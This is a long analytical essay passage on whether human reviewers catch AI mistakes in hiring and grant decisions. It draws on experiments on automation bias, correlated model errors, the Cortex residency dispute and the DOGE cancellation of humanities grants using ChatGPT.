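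Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified candidate with probability 20%. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one model with identical errors, the chance is 0.2, or one in five. In both cases she can expect two wrongful rejections from ten applications on average. The shared model adds no mistakes; it concentrates them on the same people. Out of a million qualified candidates, independent errors would probably leave nobody shut out by all ten employers, while the shared model would shut out 200,000.

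This can happen even if the models are not identical. If ten different models gave the same result for half of all candidates and independent results for the rest, a candidate's chance of being rejected by all ten would still be about one in ten.

Real models lie between the extremes, but their errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and rated some of the pairs themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human rating had a correlation of about 0.65,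 where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. This probably overstates the problem somewhat, since a mistake by the human rater makes all the models look wrong together.

Kim and colleagues simulated how such correlation affects applicants when employers each interview the top quarter of the same pool. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If they all used the same model, 75% would get none, because every employer would invite the same people. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% still got none. Some of these applicants were presumably poor matches for the job, so the 20% is not a rate of wrongful rejection. But it does show that applicants get little protection from employers buying different models.

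Part of the similarity comes from post-training, the further training that companies give a model after it has learned to predict text, for instance to make it follow instructions. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models from ten providers, each before and after post-training. Each model repeatedly chose between the same two synthetic candidates for a job. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked the rival more often than not. If each model had favoured one candidate or the other at random, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The models excluded 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after it.

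An employer would want most of that rise in agreement. The post-trained models agreed more because they gave more attention to skills and experience, and the weaker of two candidates ought to lose every time. But they also excluded 20.1% of candidates whose graduation year implied that they were 45 or older, compared with 14.5% of those who appeared to be 35 or younger. Both groups had the same qualifications, so merit cannot explain the difference. All ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

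There is less evidence from real applications. The Stanford study *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* covers about 4 million of them. According to YourTango's *Stanford Research Explains Exactly Why Getting An Interview Seems Impossible In 2026*, the screening tools recommended that 4% of people who applied for ten positions be rejected from all ten, more than chance would predict. That figure does not separate qualified from unqualified applicants either.

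Economists object to the whole argument because employers with vacancies keep going down the list until they fill them, so a shared model does not reduce the number of people hired. Kim and colleagues also simulated this, with 60 applicants and 30 employers that each hire one person. When all the employers used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the favourites could choose among several offers. A shared model also helped people who cannot apply widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

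These benefits are real, but the average satisfaction in the simulation covers only the applicants who found a job. It excludes the people the argument is about, those whom the model ranks low everywhere.

A recruiter who reads only the model's top 50 applications doesn't help them, because she leaves the shared error uncorrected. To add an independent judgment, she has to read some of the applications that the model ranked low, preferably before she sees their scores. An employer could get a similar effect without a reviewer by interviewing a few people chosen at random from below the cutoff.

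### How people decide without a model

All five arguments compare the model with a person, and people often make worse decisions than these arguments imply. The best evidence comes from matched-résumé experiments on real employers, which Gao and colleagues summarise. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in the early 2000s, and applications with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent around 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points between otherwise comparable applications to the same employer.

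Of the 13 models from 2024 or later that Gao and colleagues tested, only one had a racial gap larger than 1.6 points in either direction. Most of the models also advanced a far higher share of applicants than the employers in Boston and Chicago did, so a gap of the same number of points matters less to an applicant's chances. An employer that replaces a current model with an unaided recruiter may therefore increase racial discrimination. The comparison could come out differently for age, because every post-trained model in Bone and colleagues' experiment was less likely to pick older candidates, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points.

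People are also inconsistent. Kline, Rose and Walters found that discrimination varied greatly from one company to another, so a Black applicant's prospects depended on where she applied. Human grading varies too. Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025), from a company that sells software for recruiting junior doctors, reports that among medical schools that award "honors" in core clinical training, the share of students who receive it ranges from 5% to 99.9%. An employer should want to remove this kind of variation from its own decisions. Variation between employers, though, protects candidates, because someone who meets a hostile recruiter at one company may meet a fair one at another. A model that made all employers decide alike would remove that protection.

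Another objection is that reading every application takes time, and the work grows as online forms make applying easier. Alvin Roth (2026) describes the result in American medicine in *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*. A central system called the Match has paired medical graduates with hospital training posts since the 1950s, and since 1998 it has used an algorithm that Roth helped design. The Match relieved congestion in offers and acceptances, but electronic applications have since created new congestion in applications and interviews. A rule that a person must read every application would make applicants wait longer unless employers hired more readers or limited applications. Someone who needs a benefit payment may not be able to wait.

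The strongest field evidence for automation comes from job interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) describes the jobs as entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, contrary to professional recruiters' forecasts. The version of the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) adds that 18% more applicants started work and 17% more were still there after 30 days. Because the two increases are almost equal, the additional recruits seem to have stayed about as often as the others.

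In every group, however, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made the hiring decisions. The trial is therefore strong evidence against insisting on a human interviewer, but it gives hardly any reason to take the decision away from people. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, technical faults also disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters needed roughly twice as long to review an AI interview.

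### What better models would change

The argument from errors weakens as models improve. Even the older Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better-qualified candidate in 96% of the pairs that Castleman and colleagues gave it. If real applications were as clear-cut as those pairs, the reviewer in the earlier example, who turns 5% of correct decisions into wrong ones, would already do more harm than good. Many real applicants are probably more closely matched, but an employer that justifies human review only by the model's mistakes should still expect to lose that justification eventually.

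The argument from unusual cases weakens more slowly as models improve. A better model may recognise that a criterion does not suit a particular applicant, and could refer the application to a person. But only the organisation using the model can permit it to depart from the organisation's rule.

The arguments about answerability and reasons hold however accurate the model is. An applicant whom a flawless model rejects may still need to know why in order to retrain or apply elsewhere. The employer also chose the criteria and has to answer for them even when the model applies them perfectly.

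Greater accuracy has mixed effects on the harm from shared errors. If employers all used the same model and its rate of wrongful rejection fell from 20% to 2%, the chance that a good candidate is rejected everywhere would also fall to 2%. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make mistakes that are more alike, even when the models come from different companies. More accurate models may well reject fewer people wrongly while making it harder for each of those people to find an employer that disagrees.

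### Chad Markey's 82 applications

A dispute in American medicine in 2025 and 2026 shows how well the arguments hold up when no outsider knows who or what made the decision. Thalamus sells Cortex, a platform that gathers applications for residency, the hospital training that follows medical school, onto a dashboard. According to Futurism's account of a WIRED report, the company told the magazine that about 1,500 residency programmes use Cortex.

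Everyone agrees that Cortex displayed some wrong grades. Cortex uses text-recognition software to extract grades from transcripts, then converts them to percentiles. A piece in the journal *The Laryngoscope*, which Futurism calls an editorial and Mondaq calls a study, describes persistent errors. Mondaq also reports that physicians at a national meeting saw an applicant's grades change on the screen, and that the company's chief executive blamed a display fault that occurred when users clicked too quickly.

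In its own account from October 2025, Thalamus blames the errors on misread documents rather than on a language model making up grades. It counts 10 reported inaccuracies among more than 4,000 customer inquiries, and puts accuracy after corrections above 99.3%. The count is a poor guide to how often grades were wrong, because the 4,000 are messages from customers, not grades. If the accuracy figure means that 0.7% of grades were wrong, and the errors fell at random, about 5% of applicants with seven such grades would have at least one error. Thalamus also states that programmes could not filter, sort or automatically reject applicants on the extracted grades, and that only about 10% of programmes had used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants by then.

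Chad Markey, a student at an Ivy League medical school, applied to 82 programmes that season and received a series of rejections. He had good grades, at least ten published papers and three leaves of absence caused by a painful autoimmune disease. His record listed the leaves as "voluntary", though a letter in his application explained them. He suspected that Cortex had marked him down. According to Mondaq, he used AI coding tools to rebuild a scoring system from the company's patents and tested it on 6,000 synthetic applicants. His rebuilt system scored medically accurate descriptions of a leave far higher than "personal reasons".

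That result is about Markey's reconstruction. A patent describes something a company may build, and its customers may use something different. Thalamus denies that it scored or ranked any applicant in that cycle. It does use a language model on application texts, and says that it does so, for example, to award a badge to applicants whose personal statements show an interest in an academic career. Markey's suspicion was therefore reasonable, but nobody has shown that a score existed, or that a programme which rejected him relied on one. Five of the 82 programmes told WIRED that they did not use Cortex, and the silence of the others doesn't show whether they did.

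Markey then emailed residency administrators directly and received ten offers, presumably of interviews, since the Match allocates the posts. Futurism treats this as conclusive evidence that the algorithm rejected him, and Mondaq states outright that it did. The offers are consistent with that explanation, but they fit equally well with overloaded staff never having opened his file, or with readers having seen "voluntary leave" and assumed the worst. The emails may also have made a good impression.

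The case gives some support to the argument from errors. Thalamus writes that in each reported instance, faculty found the right grade by checking the official transcript. This is encouraging about reviewers who open the original document, but errors that faculty missed would not have been reported. The case offers mixed evidence on discretion. Mondaq asserts that a person would not have rejected Markey over the wording of his leave, but this is a guess, and the way employers treat career gaps gives little reason to be confident in it.

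If Cortex did mislead programmes about him, it misled all those that used it, because they received the same dashboard. But reviewers prejudiced against interrupted studies could have produced the same string of rejections, since every programme received the same record. The number of rejections therefore cannot show whether software was at fault.

The arguments about reasons and answerability do not depend on solving the puzzle. Markey spent months reverse-engineering software to learn something a programme could have told him in two sentences, and he deserved that explanation whether a model or a tired physician had turned him down. Thalamus decided not to email every applicant about the grade errors, to avoid what it called unnecessary panic, and later apologised to those who had wanted to know. It also promised a portal where applicants can check how Cortex displays their data. This would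 let them correct a wrong grade but not find out why a programme rejected them. To learn the reason, Markey would need the programmes' records of whether anyone opened his application and what was on the screen when they did.

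## Do human reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

Human review reduces wrongful rejections only if reviewers overturn the model more often when it is wrong than when it is right. In several experiments, they were barely more likely to overturn it when it was wrong. Reviewers did better on tasks where they were already more accurate than the model.

### Forty wrongly rejected applicants

Suppose 200 qualified people apply to an employer. The model recommends 160 of them and wrongly rejects the other 40. A reviewer considers every case with the model's advice in front of her and follows that advice 90% of the time. If she follows it as often when it is wrong as when it is right, she overturns 10% of the wrongful rejections, or 4. The other 36 people stay rejected despite her review.

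The same habit harms some of the applicants whom the model approved. If she also overrides 10% of the 160 correct recommendations, she rejects 16 more qualified people. She rescues 4, so wrongful rejections rise from 40 to 52. If the employer had her review only the rejections, she would not add these 16, but she would still rescue only 4 of the 40.

The employer might not notice, because its records would show that she changed 20 of 200 decisions, which looks like independent judgment. Another reviewer who overturned 60% of the wrongful rejections and 5% of the correct recommendations would change 32 decisions, rescuing 24 qualified people and wrongly rejecting 8. The employer's records would look much the same, but only 24 qualified people in total would end up rejected. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which of the model's decisions were wrong, and an employer's ordinary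 records don't include this. Researchers get around the problem by giving people tasks whose correct answers the researchers already know.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias occurs when people treat a system's suggestion as a strong guideline and stop looking for other information (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, 2024). The opposite mistake, often called algorithm aversion, is to ignore sound advice because it comes from a machine. The managers who overruled a job test and hired people who left sooner may have made this mistake, though some of them may have favoured candidates they liked.

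Automation bias can affect diligent reviewers too. If a model is right about 95 applicants in 100, a reviewer who always agrees with it is right 95 times, and she would have to check all 100 applications carefully to find the five errors. Since most checks find no error, she learns to see checking as a waste of time. General scepticism about AI offers little protection. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who had expressed scepticism tended to accept a system's advice when its recommendations were inconsistent.

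A reviewer's own skill at the task seems to matter more. Vaccaro and colleagues compare tasks that one group of researchers ran with the same screen, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time when they saw the AI's prediction, so they did worse with the AI than it did by itself. When identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the AI, which was better than either achieved separately. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

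Résumé screening could resemble either task. A backend engineer reading another backend engineer's résumé probably knows enough to notice when the model has missed something. A general recruiter who screens for forty different jobs is more like the people guessing at hotel reviews.

### Choosing candidates with a biased adviser

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how biased advice affects reviewers in hiring. They analysed the choices of 528 US adults, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, who screened résumés for 16 occupations ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants saw five candidates, all with men's names. Four were about equally qualified, two of them White and the other two both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable because his résumé was for a different occupation.

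Participants had four minutes to read everything and choose three people to interview. Any selection that left out the unsuitable candidate favoured one group, because it had to include two people from that group and one from the other.

Each participant did this four times, first without advice and then three times with a simulated AI that marked the candidates it recommended. The AI's advice was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, with one round of each in random order. For the moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three real language models preferred White candidates, and used either those rates or the same rates with the groups swapped. Under severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates of one group and neither of the other. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about race.

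The table shows the results for high-status jobs. The last column is the estimated probability that a participant chose two White candidates and one other.

| Advice | Share of recommendations favouring White candidates | Choices favouring White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
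| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without AI advice, participants showed almost no preference. When the AI was moderately biased, their preference matched the AI's to within about a percentage point, and when it was severely biased, they resisted its preference only about one time in ten. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs, although some of the differences under moderate bias were not statistically significant.

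Wilson and colleagues looked for factors that made participants harder to sway. Some had taken an implicit association test beforehand, which measures how quickly a person connects, say, White faces with words for high status. Employers use such tests in bias training. The paper reports that taking the test first increased selection of candidates who defied the stereotype by 13%. This is weak evidence for training reviewers, because no individual comparison was statistically significant, and the significant overall effect concerned how participants matched race to job status, not how closely they followed the AI.

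Participants' opinion of the advice made more difference, but how much depended on the direction of the bias. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4 percentage points when a severe bias matched familiar stereotypes, and by 49 points when an equally severe bias ran against those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues infer that people resist prejudice they recognise but don't notice kinds they aren't expecting. But participants gave their opinions of the advice after making their choices, so some may have been describing what they had just done. Hiring experience had no detectable effect.

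An important limitation of the experiment is that the four suitable candidates were equally good, so a participant who used the AI's advice to break the tie made no mistake about anyone's qualifications. The results show that reviewers can reproduce a model's bias almost unchanged, but not that they would reject a clearly better candidate on a model's advice. Choosing among equals is hard, and Wilson and colleagues cite research finding that people are less likely to rely too much on AI when a task is easy.

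The participants were also paid about $8.65 for a roughly 25-minute session and had no stake in the result. They picked the clearly unsuitable candidate in 345 of the 2,300 rounds, or 15%, and the researchers discarded those rounds. Recruiters who have to work with the people they choose may pay more attention, though a recruiter with a thousand applications may have less than a minute for each.

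*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made simulated hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They followed the advice equally often whether the system discriminated or was designed to be fair. The fair system made their choices less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still affected the outcome. So professional experience did not make these overseers notice that a system was discriminating, and making the system fairer did more to reduce bias than having them oversee it.

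### Recruiters who felt in control

Most of the recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed in late 2025 did not think AI influenced them in this way. One director of recruitment said, "we don't use AI to make any, like, real decisions in hiring." Yet he had Google's Gemini transcribe his conversations with hiring managers and turn them into interview questions and scoring guides, which he used with little editing. The model therefore influenced his decisions before anybody had applied. A reviewer who checks a candidate's score against a guide written by a model can tell whether the guide was applied correctly, but not whether it has the right criteria.

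The recruiter who advanced candidates "almost blindly" still felt in control because, she said, she was the one responsible and the bot would do only what she told it to. She may well be responsible, but that does not help her notice a bad recommendation.

Surati and colleagues also report signs that recruiters are losing the skill of evaluating applicants, most severely among junior staff. If that is right, review will get worse the longer a company relies on a model, because a recruiter who has rarely read applications without a summary has little to compare the summary with. However, interviews with 22 people cannot establish this trend, and a few interviewees said AI had helped them learn about unfamiliar jobs.

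Many of these recruiters distrusted applicants more than they distrusted AI. When a résumé closely matched the job description, they now suspected that a chatbot had written it, and several fell back on "gut instinct" or on whether a person suited the company's culture. One admitted that her own bias was "so imbued in all of our hiring". The recruiters let the model do much of the checkable work, such as comparing a résumé with the requirements, and themselves made the judgments that are hardest to check.

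### What hundreds of experiments show on average

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems they examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. To compare different tasks they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average result of people with AI − average result of the comparison group) / standard deviation

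People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The loss was larger when the AI alone did better than people alone (*g* = −0.54). When people alone did better than the AI, the combination did better than both (*g* = 0.46). Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference.

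Few of those experiments involved language models, so the finding could have been out of date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with studies of generative AI only. They had AI agents find the papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most studies did not test the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so individual results may contain errors, but the overall pattern matches the one they had found by hand.

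If an employer's recruiters now read every application without help, showing them a model's assessment will probably improve their decisions. But letting recruiters overrule a model that is already more accurate than they are will probably make the decisions worse. Few employers know which situation they are in, and the averages cover many tasks unrelated to hiring. The "better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because the researchers could see afterwards which had performed better, while an employer has to choose beforehand.

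Reviewers may also do little about errors that employers share by using the same model. Roy and colleagues cite research in which working with AI made individuals more accurate but their judgments more alike.

### The humanities grants

US court records document a case in which officials accepted a chatbot's conclusions almost without reading them. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholars, writers and research organisations. In April 2025 Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. The recipients had already won these grants, and some said they had taken leave from their jobs to do the work.

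President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated the grants made since January 2021 for any connection to DEI and marked 1,162 of them "N/A". According to the *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) from the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the groups that sued, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each of these grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no and give a reason, all in under 120 characters, but did not define DEI.

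According to Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the projects that ChatGPT classified as DEI included a history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes and an effort to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had not looked at the grant applications. Fox copied ChatGPT's reasons word for word into a spreadsheet of 1,057 grants labelled as DEI, which also included the grants that NEH staff had flagged.

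Automation bias is only part of the explanation. Fox and Cavanaugh were looking for grants to cancel, and asking whether a project relates "at all" to something makes a yes more likely. Under oath, Fox defended some of the labels, including one for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, arguing that the film focused on a specific race. Fox and Cavanaugh also went through about 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, and treated them as wasteful unless they fitted the administration's priorities. They spared only about 40 grants in all, so more accurate answers from ChatGPT might have saved few of the others.

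Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, objected without knowing that ChatGPT had written the reasons. On April 1 he emailed Fox that projects should continue if the stated reason showed no DEI component, but he acknowledged that the decision was up to Fox and Cavanaugh. They rejected his recommendation, and DOGE staff then typed his signature on the termination letters. Recipients would have thought that the head of the agency had made the decision.

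ChatGPT's role emerged only through the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed any use of AI, and produced about 3,700 more after Judge McMahon ordered it to complete the record. It also argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. According to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026), McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". She ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that she ordered the government to withdraw the letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately.

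### Can a review requirement do harm?

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human oversight can leave the public worse off. When critics object that an algorithm makes errors, treats groups unfairly or cannot handle unusual cases, the agency using it answers that a person will check the output. If that person can't correct these faults, the agency has quieted its critics without fixing the algorithm, and it adopts a tool it would otherwise have had to defend on its merits. When the tool harms someone, the agency can also avoid accountability by pointing to the oversight.

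The argument rests on two claims about behavior. The first is that reviewers mostly fail to correct algorithms. Hiring experiments support this for biased advice, though less clearly for plain mistakes. The second is that a promise of review makes officials and the public accept tools they would otherwise refuse. There is much less evidence for this. Employers often describe their screening tools as only supporting human decisions, which suggests that they find the description useful, but nobody has shown that they would give up the tools if they could no longer describe them that way.

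The grant case fits Green's worry in one respect, because the letters bearing McDonald's name would have satisfied a rule that required only an official's signature. But dropping the requirement would not have protected the grant holders, since DOGE could have cancelled the grants without any signature. Green's argument is therefore strongest as a reason to make agencies show that their reviewers correct errors before they rely on review to justify a tool. It is a weaker reason to take people out of the process.

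### Why some researchers still favour review

Wilson and colleagues found that people copied a biased AI, but they still want humans involved in hiring decisions because of human flexibility, accountability and moral capacity. They cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on an AI's recommendations once they noticed the bias. Reviewers may therefore be able to resist bad advice if they can see what is wrong with it, but many faults, such as the effect of a name on a score, cannot be seen in a single case.

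Another reply is that researchers have mostly tested a poor way of combining people with AI. In the usual experiment, the AI makes a complete decision and a person accepts or changes it. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task from the start. On average, the combination did better in those three (*g* = 0.22), but with so few results this could easily be chance. In the 2026 analysis, which drew on more studies, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results, relative both to people alone and to whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. This is promising but not yet proof, because studies that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways.

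The participants in these experiments may also be worse reviewers than the people employers could use. In the 2026 analysis, participants hired through crowdwork sites gained less from AI than others did. Experts might therefore do better, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one.

McDonald's testimony offers some support for expert review. When lawyers showed him several of ChatGPT's reasons during the lawsuit, he recognised they were faulty. One reason was that a project to digitise antique anatomical books with movable flaps promoted "inclusivity", which he said mischaracterised the grant. To see this, he needed only to read the reason and know what the grant was for. But the lawyers had picked out those examples for him. In April 2025 he had to deal with a spreadsheet of more than a thousand grants, and with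 two men who were free to ignore him.

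## What does a review need in order to change outcomes?

Michael McDonald's knowledge did little to protect the humanities grants, because he could not overrule the men cutting them. An employer that wants review to change results has to decide who does it, what the reviewer sees and when, how long she has, whose files she reads, and what happens when an applicant complains. Researchers have tested some of these choices repeatedly and others hardly at all. Much of the better evidence comes from medicine, where the right answer is easier to establish than in hiring.

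### Who reviews

A reviewer's experience in recruiting can help or hurt. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software job that required mathematics. The applications came from survey data that included people's maths test results, so each had a right answer. Some recruiters worked without an AI, and the others had one that was fairly weak, good or perfect, and knew which. Recruiters with better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than recruiters with weaker AI.

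This result came mainly from experienced recruiters, who improved on weak advice by thinking for themselves but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the advice was very good. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Here too, those with more professional experience relied less on the AI. Relying less on a model helps only if it is often wrong or the reviewer can tell when it is. An employer should therefore choose reviewers by how well they can judge the particular job. For the backend vacancy, that probably means a backend engineer, even if a recruiter has screened applicants for longer.

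Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may get the best combined result from people and AI by using a lower-quality AI. In résumé screening this would be a bad choice, because a lower-quality AI makes more mistakes about the applicants whose files nobody opens.

The reviewer also needs to be free to disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the system should not harm an "overseer's" career when the employer measures throughput. A recruiter who has a target of 200 files a day and must defend every override to her manager will soon learn to agree with the system.

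### Judging before seeing the score

If a reviewer records her own view before she sees the model's, the model cannot influence that first view. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of this order in *Who Goes First?*, with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's answers from the start, while others made a provisional diagnosis first. The second group agreed with the AI less often and took no longer.

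However, the radiologists agreed with the AI less whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed their first answer when the AI's differed. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they were rejecting good advice as well as bad. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. An employer that has reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer should therefore send disagreements to a second person automatically.

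Other experiments give mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite three. Judging first reduced reliance on wrong advice in one, improved predictions only marginally in another, and made no detectable difference in the third. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which none of three methods of making people think harder reduced the AI's biasing effect.

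A more promising approach is to give the reviewer part of the question without showing her the model's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's suggestions helped people on the 46 questions it had answered correctly, but not meaningfully on the 76 it had got wrong. People who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern. In hiring, a reviewer could answer "Does this résumé show three years of backend work?" without knowing that the model gave the applicant a score of 58.

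### What is in the file, and how long she has

Roy and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs the source evidence, a defined checking task and the authority to act on discrepancies. For the programmer whose work history the software lost, the reviewer can catch the error only if she sees the original résumé beside the extracted text. Roy and colleagues also want the record to distinguish a finding that an applicant knows SQL from a decision to waive the SQL requirement, since the applicant is shortlisted either way. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such records help reviewers catch mistakes.

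*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A quotation from the résumé with a link to the page probably meets this condition, but a paragraph about the applicant's "strong alignment" with the role doesn't, because the reviewer would have to read the whole résumé to check it.

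Sometimes a résumé contains too little information to judge a candidate well. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in early-career technical hiring, in which finalists chosen with information from AI-led interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. When the résumé is inadequate, an employer may gain more from collecting better evidence than from a second reading of it.

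The time available to reviewers also matters. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images they showed to pathologists. Wrong advice led the pathologists to abandon a correct estimate at a rate of about 7%, and the time limit did not raise that rate. It did make them rely on the AI more, and the resulting errors were larger. Even with plenty of time, reviewers may not read carefully. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time on files that came with better advice.

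### Looking beyond the model's list

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, provides evidence of what happens when recruiters search beyond a model's recommendations. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy, and since 2023 they have been able to start with 100 candidates recommended by an AI. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months and compared women's chance of selection with men's as a ratio, where 1 means equal chances.

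| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, without review | 0.70 |
| People whom recruiters contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| People whom recruiters found by their own search, ignoring the list | 0.81 |
| People whom recruiters found by further search, after checking the list | 0.88 |

Recruiters removed part of the imbalance when they reviewed the AI's list, and the candidates they found outside the list were even more balanced. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to how hard the vacancy looked, so the comparison was not randomised. The ratio also compares the people recruiters contacted with everyone available in the database, so it does not show that the recruiters found better candidates, and Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired.

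### Written reasons and appeals

If an employer requires reviewers to give a written reason only when they override the model, agreeing is easier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends documenting the reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and auditing a sample of the agreements.

Writing reasons does not reliably make people reconsider. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on an AI after they had to consider why its suggestion might be wrong, although they often found the most effective methods frustrating. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions made participants more critical of the AI's suggestions, yet they still tended to follow it when it was wrong. A recruiter asked for a general reason can paste "not a strong match" 200 times or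 have a chatbot vary the wording. A narrow question, such as "Which required qualification is missing, and where did you look for it?", is harder to answer without thinking, and someone else can check the answer.

An appeal brings in someone who has a strong motive to find the mistake and knows things the reviewer doesn't. The programmer knows she worked at a second company for four years. But she can point this out only if the employer tells her what its decision relied on, and a correction helps her only if it comes before the employer hires someone else. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that a different person should re-examine the case. Otherwise the recruiter who trusted the score the first time may trust it again.

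### How to tell whether review works

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it is easy to misread. A reviewer who reverses 1% of the model's rejections may be catching every wrongful one if 1% are wrongful, but she is missing at least nine out of ten if 10% are. A higher rate doesn't prove that the review is good either, since managers who often overruled a job test made worse hires. The employer needs to know how often the model is wrong and whether the reviewer reverses the right decisions.

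An employer can answer the second question directly by planting test cases. It writes a résumé that meets every stated criterion, attaches a low score and a plausible false reason, and places it among the real files. It also plants some justified rejections to see how often the reviewer reverses a correct decision. The employer can produce such résumés with little effort by adding or removing listed qualifications, as Castleman and colleagues did. Someone still has to check them, because when these researchers inspected 80 generated pairs by hand, they had to remove four with errors.

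A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 12 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 70%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. But a reviewer who expects to find a few has a reason to keep looking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, draws this second use from older research on automation, in which experts stopped paying attention when a system was reliably right and recovered when its reliability varied.

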